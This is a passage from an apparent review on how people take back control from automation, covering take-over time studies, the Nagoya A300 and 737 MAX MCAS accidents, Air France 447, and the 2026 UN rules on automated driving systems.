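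Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and they handled failures no worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation, which guided crews through procedures and kept working while a plant valve failed. They added that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, rather than what the readings were, and that the crews' own ratings showed a trend towards feeling out of the loop. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect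 on performance.

The argument depends partly on what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) objects that an overly narrow definition limits what models of human performance can explain. A person may request a handover because the automation is wrong or because something else has broken, so both kinds of failure matter here. The nuclear result is somewhat reassuring about the second kind but of little help with the first. Wickens and colleagues also concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

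A small experiment with pilots fits the advice about keeping people involved. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots follow a flight path, watch lights and gauges, and attack ground targets in a simulator. Under full automation, the computer found each target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot kept the decision to release. Pilots responded faster to the gauges under partial automation, even though they had more to do. Hancock had predicted that being responsible for an action they could not control would add to pilots' workload. The automated trials lasted only six minutes each, so the experiment did not test what happens after hours of uneventful flight.

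### Seeing the problem and not acting

A person can look at a hazard and still not take over. In test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. A later analysis found that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed, and that requiring hands on the wheel did not change how drivers responded.

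These drivers seem to have failed at the second step. They had seen the object but did not understand that they needed to act. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop, and waiting two seconds to see whether the car will brake on its own adds another 55. A camera that checks where the driver is looking can detect a failure to watch the road, but not a mistaken belief about what the car will do.

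### Buttons, pedals and force

Pressing a disconnect button has only one meaning, so a machine has little trouble recognising it, but the person has to remember the button and find it under stress. People use pedals, steering wheels and control columns in an emergency without thinking, but the same movement can mean several things. In many cars, braking switches cruise control off, while pressing the accelerator overrides it only until the driver lifts their foot.

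Pedal overrides can also fail when drivers need them. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which an emergency braking system braked for no reason, and 25 of 32 drivers could not override it by pressing the accelerator. Sixteen of the drivers had received the kind of information that real car manuals contain. At least nine of those 16 failed, since only seven drivers succeeded overall.

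A system that treats steering as a request for control needs a threshold, because resting hands and bumps in the road also produce small turning forces on the wheel. In an invented example, these incidental forces occur 20 times an hour and average 0.5 newton-metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A driver's first deliberate pull averages 3 newton-metres, with a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a bell curve.

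| Threshold (newton-metres) | Accidental releases | Deliberate pulls that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | About 3 an hour | 2% |
| 1.5 | One every 2 hours | 7% |
| 2.0 | One every 37 hours | 16% |
| 2.5 | One every 1,600 hours | 31% |

A low threshold for taking over can transfer control by accident, sometimes without the person noticing, while a high one makes the person struggle against the automation. No setting avoids both problems. A driver whose first pull on the wheel fails will usually pull harder, which makes success more likely. But when the automation disengages, nothing opposes the driver's force, and the car may swerve further than intended.

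Designers can require the force to stay above a threshold for a minimum time. This filters out knocks and potholes, but at 120 kilometres an hour a vehicle travels about 17 metres during a half-second delay. Designers can also vary the threshold with the situation, for instance to make accidental release harder close to the ground. That can be dangerous if the user has learned a different rule from the one the machine uses, as happened at Nagoya.

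The law may require an override without settling how a person takes control or whether the machine yields. For example, an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic permits hands-free driving if the driver can override the system or switch it off, according to *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*.

### Limits that a pilot can and cannot exceed

Some automation leaves the pilot flying but restricts what the pilot can do. Airbus's electronically controlled airliners, starting with the A320, have hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. They also keep the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, below the point where the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Past about 35 degrees of bank,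 the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot quickly use all the performance the aircraft can safely deliver. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. With a soft limit, the pilot has to make that judgement while frightened and short of time. After an A320 lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, American investigators found that its protections had allowed the captain to pull fully back without risk of stalling, but that the software had also reduced the effect of his final nose-up inputs.

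Soft limits are better if the designers failed to imagine the emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 9,000 metres over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g. The pull damaged the aircraft, but it landed. Defenders of soft limits cite this example because a hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented the recovery, but hard limits might also have prevented the roll and dive that made the pull necessary.

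A hard limit can also act wrongly when its sensors fail. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze during the climb from Bilbao. The protection system acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. German investigators reported that the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick well back, and later restored normal handling by switching off part of the air data system. A crew can therefore sometimes disable even a hard limit, but has to know how.

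### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The official account is the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The FAA, the American aviation regulator, summarises its findings in *Airbus 300B4-622R*.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around levers, which activate go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. While pushing the control column forward to descend, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode.

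The column now moved the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, to push the nose down, while the autopilot moved the stabilizer, a tail surface about three times as large, to bring the nose up. As the first officer pushed harder, the autopilot compensated for his input as it would for any disturbance to its climb. This lasted about 30 seconds, and the stabilizer went from −5.3 degrees to about −12.3, its nose-up limit.

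A force of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force would have done so in land or go-around mode. The pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, while the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. Airbus had warned of this in the operating manual and had assumed that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long.

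The first officer also tried the trim switches on the column, which normally move the stabilizer but do not work while the autopilot is on. The sound that warns of stabilizer movement was off for the same reason. The position indicators were outside the pilots' forward view, and the cockpit was dark.

The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. Stall protection then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over at roughly 500 feet, unaware of the stabilizer's position, and found that pushing the column fully forward was not enough. He attempted a go-around, but the extra thrust raised the nose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

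Earlier incidents had shown the danger. In 1985, the crew of another A300 pushed against the autopilot until the stabilizer reached its limit, and recovered after the nose had risen to 24 degrees. A similar conflict followed an accidental go-around near Helsinki in 1989. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed maintenance. The struggle at Nagoya took place well above 400 feet, so the modified autopilot would have disconnected once the first officer pushed with that much force.

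The FAA says the Japanese investigation focused primarily on crew error, whereas FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines* reported that the investigation faulted the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew and their training. The investigation's recommendations support FlightGlobal's account, since they included changes to how the autopilot is overridden and disconnected. Four months after the crash, the NTSB (1994), the American accident investigation board, had already called for an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot applies a specified force, in any mode and at any altitude.

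### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high and the pilots were flying by hand. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing disabled this interruption for MCAS, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle.

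Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In their final 2019 report, Indonesian investigators found that one sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to keep up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, reasoning that a crew would treat a fault in it as a runaway stabilizer and use the two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had used those switches, without knowing about MCAS, and landed safely.

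Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. By then Boeing and the American regulator had told airlines how to respond. According to the Ethiopian investigation, the crew used the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was already far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew then appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's handling of thrust and trim.

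Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column.

### Refusing to yield, and not knowing how to make the machine yield

| Pilot's input | A300 autopilot in go-around mode | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Push or pull the column | Moves the elevator, but the stabilizer keeps moving the other way | The same |
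| Electric trim switches | No effect | Stop MCAS, which can restart after five seconds |
| Manual trim wheel | Overrides the automatic trim | Moves the stabilizer, but may be too heavy at high speed |
| Disconnect or cutout switch | Stops the autopilot, leaves the stabilizer where it is | Stops MCAS, leaves the stabilizer where it is |

At Nagoya and on the Lion Air flight, the crew could have stopped the automation with a working off switch if they had known which control to use and used it early. But it is hard to blame only a gap in the pilots' knowledge, because they were pushing or pulling the column, as pilots do when the nose goes the wrong way, and the designers had decided that this would not count as a request for control.

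Training can teach a crew which switch to use, but only a design change can make the machine respond to the input the crew is already making. After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB asked for both. The Ethiopian crash is a good reason not to rely on training alone, because that crew had been told about the switches and still could not recover.

When the captain took over at Nagoya, the autopilot had already disengaged, but it had left the stabilizer in a position where he could not control the aircraft with the column. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) recommends clear signals for when and why control changes hands. The Nagoya crash suggests that these signals should also show the state in which the machine leaves the controls.

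### When a machine should refuse or delay

The best reason for a machine to keep control is that the person's input does not express a decision. A fighter pilot who passes out in a hard turn, for example, may still have a hand on the stick. Vogl and colleagues expect that automation able to take over quickly from an impaired pilot will save lives and aircraft.

The US Air Force began fitting such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to its F-16s in 2014. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and the system recovered his F-16 as an instructor in another aircraft shouted at him to pull up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more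 than ten pilots.

There is no time to ask the pilot first. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second in a 30-degree dive loses about 140 metres of height during a 5 g recovery, by a simple calculation that ignores the time needed to roll upright. It loses another 100 metres for every second spent waiting for an answer, and an unconscious pilot will not answer.

The system's developers ranked avoiding a collision below two other aims, doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so it takes control less often from someone who is deliberately flying low. It resists ordinary inputs for a few seconds during the recovery, but a conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

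MCAS also acted against the pilots' inputs, but it could do so repeatedly based on one faulty sensor, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. A machine's refusal to yield is easier to defend when it is brief, when delay would be fatal, and when the person has a distinct way to insist. Even then, the machine can be wrong about the danger. An emergency braking system that ignores a light press on the accelerator may protect a driver who has hit the wrong pedal, but it will also keep braking when it falsely detects an obstacle.

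## How long people need after a take-over request

A take-over request is only useful if the car can keep driving for longer than the person needs to get ready. Researchers use the term *time budget* for the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer drive, such as the start of roadworks. The time the person needs is harder to define, because drivers get ready in stages and most experiments stop measuring before the driver is fully ready.

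### From the chime to stable control

A driver who is reading when the chime sounds has to hear it, understand what it means, look up at the road, put the book down, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They then make their first input by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. They also have to work out what is going on around the car, such as whether the next lane is free and how fast the traffic ahead is moving. Until they have done all this, they can't drive as steadily as someone who has been driving all along.

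Take-over time ends at the driver's first input, which researchers define in two ways, according to a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Some experimenters stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually identified by a wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or brake pedal movement of more than 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because the time people take to return their hands to the wheel varies little between situations and may be mostly reflex. However, a wheel-angle threshold cannot distinguish a deliberate input from a startled one.

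The stages also overlap, because a driver's hands can be moving while their eyes are still searching the road. How soon the hands reach the wheel depends largely on where they were and what they were holding, while how soon the driver understands the scene depends on how complicated it is. A driver can therefore steer within two seconds but take much longer to work out whether that was right.

Drivers take longer still to steer steadily. They regain the feel of the car by making small corrections and seeing the effect, which they cannot do until they have control. In a simulator experiment that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to steady their position in the lane. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

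### What 129 experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of take-over times. It covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. In all of the experiments, drivers responded to a request or to an event on the road, so the data don't include take-overs that drivers chose to make unprompted. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

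Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect because everything else stays the same. They then correlated the features of each experiment with its average take-over time, which uses far more data but cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between experiments.

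Urgency affected take-over time in all three analyses. Within experiments, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average than drivers with a shorter one. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal, though few experiments made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect, even though the experiments compared people in their twenties with people of around 70.

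The model shows roughly how much each factor matters. Its baseline is an urgent, audible request to a driver who is looking at something other than the road, has nothing in their hands and has no other traffic to consider.

| Change from the baseline | Predicted average (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 |
| Driver was supposed to be watching the road | 1.62 |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
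| Driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |

The effects multiply, so the model's coefficients give an average take-over time of about 5.2 seconds, more than twice the baseline, for a driver who is holding a device, has other traffic to consider and is under little pressure.

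Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and shift in their seats before taking the wheel. A longer take-over time can be a good sign, and a very short one may mean that the driver swerved or braked hard because there was no time to do anything else. Some of the experiments found such abrupt reactions when time budgets were short or drivers were under mental strain. Since the meta-analysis covers speed but not quality, it cannot show which fast take-overs were good.

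The averages also understate how long drivers need. Participants who never responded had no response time to record, so the averages leave out the slowest people. In 92 of the 129 experiments, participants went through more than one condition, and people who have just practised are faster. Participants were also in an experiment on automated driving, so a request would hardly have surprised them. All but five of the experiments in the most realistic category used a moving simulator rather than a real car.

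Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 take-overs on the road, reported by four manufacturers, in which drivers took 1.14 seconds on average. They attribute the gap between this average and simulator results to the use of real cars. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the car and step in, so the average is a poor guide to how long someone who has been reading for half an hour would need.

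### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most of these experiments put an obstacle in the road, but many real requests will come well before a motorway exit or the end of a mapped stretch. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) studied such non-urgent requests by having 26 people drive at 70 miles an hour in a simulator with the automation on. At random moments, an icon appeared and a computer voice asked them to resume control. There was no hazard on the road, and drivers could take over when they felt ready.

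The median take-over time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times varied much more, from about 2 seconds to almost 26, and the slowest driver had only been watching the road.

The driver who took 26 seconds may not have needed that long, since some people presumably saw no reason to rush with no hazard in sight. A car therefore cannot treat a lack of response as proof that the driver is unable to take over. Ten seconds after a non-urgent request, a driver who has not yet responded may be asleep or may still be checking the mirror.

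Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. The most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, with average take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. These times came from different experiments, so the budget may not be the only cause of the differences. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues include, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and their average take-over times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Drivers with 15 seconds made their first input only about one second later than those with 3, which left them about 11 more seconds to look around and steer.

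A later chapter of *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) examines what drivers do after their first input. It tracks lane position and steering angle over time after people resume control at their own pace, and compares them with ordinary manual driving. This comparison is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know than another measurement of when the driver first moved the wheel.

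### Why the average fails the slowest drivers

Take-over times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no upper limit, so a few people take far longer than the rest. A time budget equal to the average would be too short for a large share of drivers.

In one experiment from the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to make their first input, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The table gives the share of drivers whose first input would come after the time budget had run out, assuming their times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data. The last column gives the share who would have less than four seconds left after their first input. In another experiment in the review, four seconds was the smallest margin that kept collisions within the limit the researchers had set.

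| Time budget | First input comes too late | Less than four seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% | Nearly all |
| 7 seconds | 8% | 76% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% | 16% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | 0.6% |

These drivers were under little time pressure, and most would have hurried if they had seen a hazard, so the table underestimates how many drivers would take over in time when the budget is short. It overestimates how many would when the budget is long, because a smooth curve leaves out people who have fallen asleep or left their seat. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their own data. They found that conditions with slower average times also had a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how long the slowest drivers take. But accidents may come from the one driver in 100,000, and an experiment with 20 participants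 is very unlikely to include that person.

### Choosing a time budget

Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but several researchers have found this too short. In the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Much of this range comes from which budgets the experimenters chose to test, rather than from disagreement about drivers. In eight of the experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can show that 7 is better but not that it is enough.

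The review proposes that cars should stop using one fixed number. The car would predict how long this driver needs in this situation, then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

Liang and colleagues use the tabulated experiments to calculate an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the time budget would cover what happens after the driver's first input. The best-established data sources for predicting take-over time are sensors in the wheel and pedals and the car's data on surrounding traffic. Heart rate and other bodily signals are less reliable. The buffer would also have to allow for prediction errors, which matter most when a slow driver is predicted to be fast.

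They also argue that the outcome improves as the time budget grows, peaks, and then slowly gets worse, because a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm or find the wait annoying. Solid evidence supports the improvement, but they only sketch the decline, which concerns comfort and efficiency more than safety. In one experiment they cite, elderly drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

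A more basic limit on an adaptive time budget is how early the car detects the need for a handover. The car can delay its request to a quick driver, but it cannot alert a slow driver before that point. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it first detects roadworks 300 metres ahead, it can give the driver at most about 8 seconds, unless it slows down. Better sensors, maps and warnings from other vehicles would all help the slowest drivers more than a better chime, and Zhang and colleagues recommend roughly the same.

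### When nobody answers

No practical time budget is long enough for a driver who is asleep or ill, so the car needs a plan for when the driver doesn't respond. For automated lane keeping, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires that if a take-over request, which it calls a "transition demand", goes unanswered, "the system shall perform a minimum risk manoeuvre".

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
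|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warn the driver, keep driving, and shut off films or other non-driving content on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Slow down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| End | Come to a standstill, unless the driver takes over first |

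At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car would travel 361 metres while it waited for the driver to respond and at least another 163 while it braked. It would take about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop after the first warning. In a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

The timing of the request depends on the kind of event. A motorway exit is a "planned event" because it is known in advance, and the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it. Roadworks and missing lane markings are among the regulation's examples of an "unplanned event", for which the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The problem may be less than ten seconds away, so even during the ten seconds the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane without the driver's help,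 at any speed at which it operates.

The regulation also prohibits the system from abruptly giving up control just before a crash. If there is a risk of a collision that the system may not be able to avoid, it "shall not deactivate or unreasonably switch the control strategy".

During a take-over request, taking hold of the wheel counts as a response only if the car can also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from where they are looking. This guards against a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex while still watching a film, but it doesn't confirm that the driver understands the situation. Shutting off the car's own screens is also sensible, but it doesn't stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book, and in the meta-analysis, holding a device slowed drivers far more than a visual task that left their hands free.

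With this kind of fallback, the ten seconds need not be enough for every driver. If a driver needs twelve, the car begins to brake, which is unpleasant but far better than having nobody steer it. The danger then comes at the end of the manoeuvre, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 kilometres an hour only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The car must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before it begins such a lane change.

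### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system on one kind of road, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in general, from cars that may call on a driver to cars that have none. The rules are set out in two texts with shared technical requirements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview from before the vote, one is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to use.

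The new rules work differently from Regulation 157. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records Japan's representative explaining that they depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and its monitoring of cars in service. The standard is a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer that relies on take-over requests would therefore have to defend its time budget with evidence about real drivers, including slow ones. This could be stricter or looser than a fixed ten seconds, depending on how rigorously the authorities examine that evidence.

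The rules on take-over requests separate features that need a "fallback user", a person who must resume control when asked, from features that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a system that needs a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. This check is meant to prevent confusion about who is driving. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. An amendment from May concerned gaze directed to the area relevant to driving, which suggests that a system may use the direction of a person's eyes as part of its evidence of readiness.

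A car must still be able to stop safely when it has a fallback user, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal by SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation. Under the proposal, when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, features with and without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules.

Police officers and others who direct traffic may give instructions that an automated driving system cannot follow. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that a car with a fallback user could comply with such an instruction by passing control to that user.

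The rules are less favourable to handover on request than Regulation 157, under which there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". As an example of a safeguard against misuse, Inside Global Tech cites disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. In a car built that way, the driver beside the lorry could not end the automation by braking, but would have to ask the system to deactivate and wait until it did. This would prevent accidental take-overs, and it makes sense for a robotaxi whose passenger might knock the wheel. In a car with a capable driver in the seat, though, it removes the quickest way to correct the system's mistakes. Some automated vehicles will have no wheel or pedals, so a right to take over the driving could not apply to all of them.

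The regulation probably does not apply yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still described it as a draft and set out how countries could object or opt out. Regulation 157 went through the same procedure in 2020 and took effect exactly six months after its notice. On the same schedule, the new regulation would take effect at the end of January 2027.

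### Cars that let the driver look away

Engineers call a car *conditionally automated*, or Level 3, if the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. It worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and later at up to 95. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that was limited to 60 kilometres an hour.

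In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, citing modest demand and high costs. It turned instead to a system that does more of the driving, including in cities, but requires the driver to keep watching. BMW dropped its system from the revised 7 Series the same year, reportedly also for commercial reasons. These decisions are evidence that few buyers would pay thousands of euros to look away from slow traffic on some motorways. They are not evidence about how people handle take-over requests, because neither company blamed drivers who were too slow to take over. Such cars do cost more because they need backup steering, brakes and sensors to keep driving safely after a failure, but a car with no driver would need those as well.

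Other companies are still going ahead. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would sell a car with "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In December 2025, the Chinese government approved the country's first two conditionally automated models, both from Chinese manufacturers and limited to certain roads and to speeds of 50 or 80 kilometres an hour. Volkswagen is developing assisted and automated driving in China through Carizon, its joint venture with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, and said in November 2025 that Carizon would design its own chip for these systems. Neither General Motors nor Volkswagen has yet shown that customers will pay for a car that may require them to take back control.

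## Automation surprise during a handover

A driver with ten seconds to take over can use them well only if they know that control is being handed to them, which tasks they are taking on, and what state the car is in. A driver who is wrong about any of these will spend part of the ten seconds correcting the mistake. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) is a standard account of the problem. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises the evidence from simulator studies, surveys of pilots and incident reports.

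### How a surprise develops

An automation surprise begins when a pilot makes a wrong entry, or when the automation changes mode by itself because the aircraft has met a condition in its program. From then on, what the crew expects the automation to do differs from what it will do. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover this when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and not from their displays. If the aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute and the crew notices 20 seconds late, it is almost 700 feet too low.

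Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Having many modes matters mainly because it widens the gaps in users' understanding. Training managers told researchers that they taught pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the rest in service, and one thought that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

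An unprompted handover always meets the first condition, because the machine starts it. It also tends to come at a bad time. Woods and Sarter argue that a crew needs more information and communication as its situation gets worse, so automation that is hard to understand adds the most work when the crew has the least attention to spare. When a fault causes the handover, the crew has to fly the aircraft, deal with the fault and make sense of the automation at the same time.

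### How often pilots are surprised

Most research on automation surprise took place in simulators, so de Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about ordinary flights. The pilots reported about three surprises a year each. The aircraft ended up in an undesired state in fewer than 10% of the cases the paper reviewed. At an airline with 1,000 pilots, these rates would mean up to 3,000 surprises and 300 undesired states a year, or fewer if both pilots in a cockpit reported the same event.

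The survey covered surprises of every kind, so it does not give a rate for handovers. It also relied on pilots' memories, and pilots cannot report mode changes they never noticed. The real rate of mismatches between crews and automation is therefore probably higher than three per pilot per year, though many of the unnoticed ones must have been harmless.

Researchers disagree about what an automation surprise is. Some see it as an individual's failure to have a correct picture of the automation. Others see it as a breakdown in sensemaking, the continuous effort of a crew, with its instruments and procedures, to maintain a plausible account of events. In *Models of Automation surprise*, De Boer and Dekker compared the two models in a field survey, and the data fitted the sensemaking model well. However, people who describe an event afterwards tend to turn it into a coherent story, which may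 have favoured that model. The choice of model affects the remedy. If the fault lies in one pilot's attention, more vigilance or training should help, while the sensemaking model also calls for looking at what the displays and the other pilot contributed.

What counts as an automation failure is disputed, and *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the concept has limits as more is counted as part of the system. On Air France flight 447, for example, the autopilot disconnected as designed when the airspeed sensors iced up, so the automation failed only if the sensors and displays count as part of it.

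### Air France 447: a handover the crew noticed

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers no longer had consistent readings. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling.

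The release was abrupt but easy to notice. A warning light came on, an alarm sounded, and the pilot flying said that he had the controls. His colleague acknowledged this.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The aircraft has rolled 8 degrees to the right with nobody steering |
| About 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly after the pilot pulls the nose up |
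| About 10 seconds | Both pilots remark that they have lost their speed indications |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again, and then sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 30 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilots knew at once that they were flying manually, but they had to infer why. The screen that lists faults showed consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and the change of flight-control mode, but had no message about the conflicting airspeeds that caused them. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which French investigators thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast. That fear would encourage a pilot to raise the nose, which is the wrong response to an approaching stall.

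The aircraft also handled differently than it had a moment before. In roll, the stick now moved the control surfaces directly, and the pilot overcorrected from side to side. In pitch, the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight with almost no input, but he pulled back sharply and kept the nose too high. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

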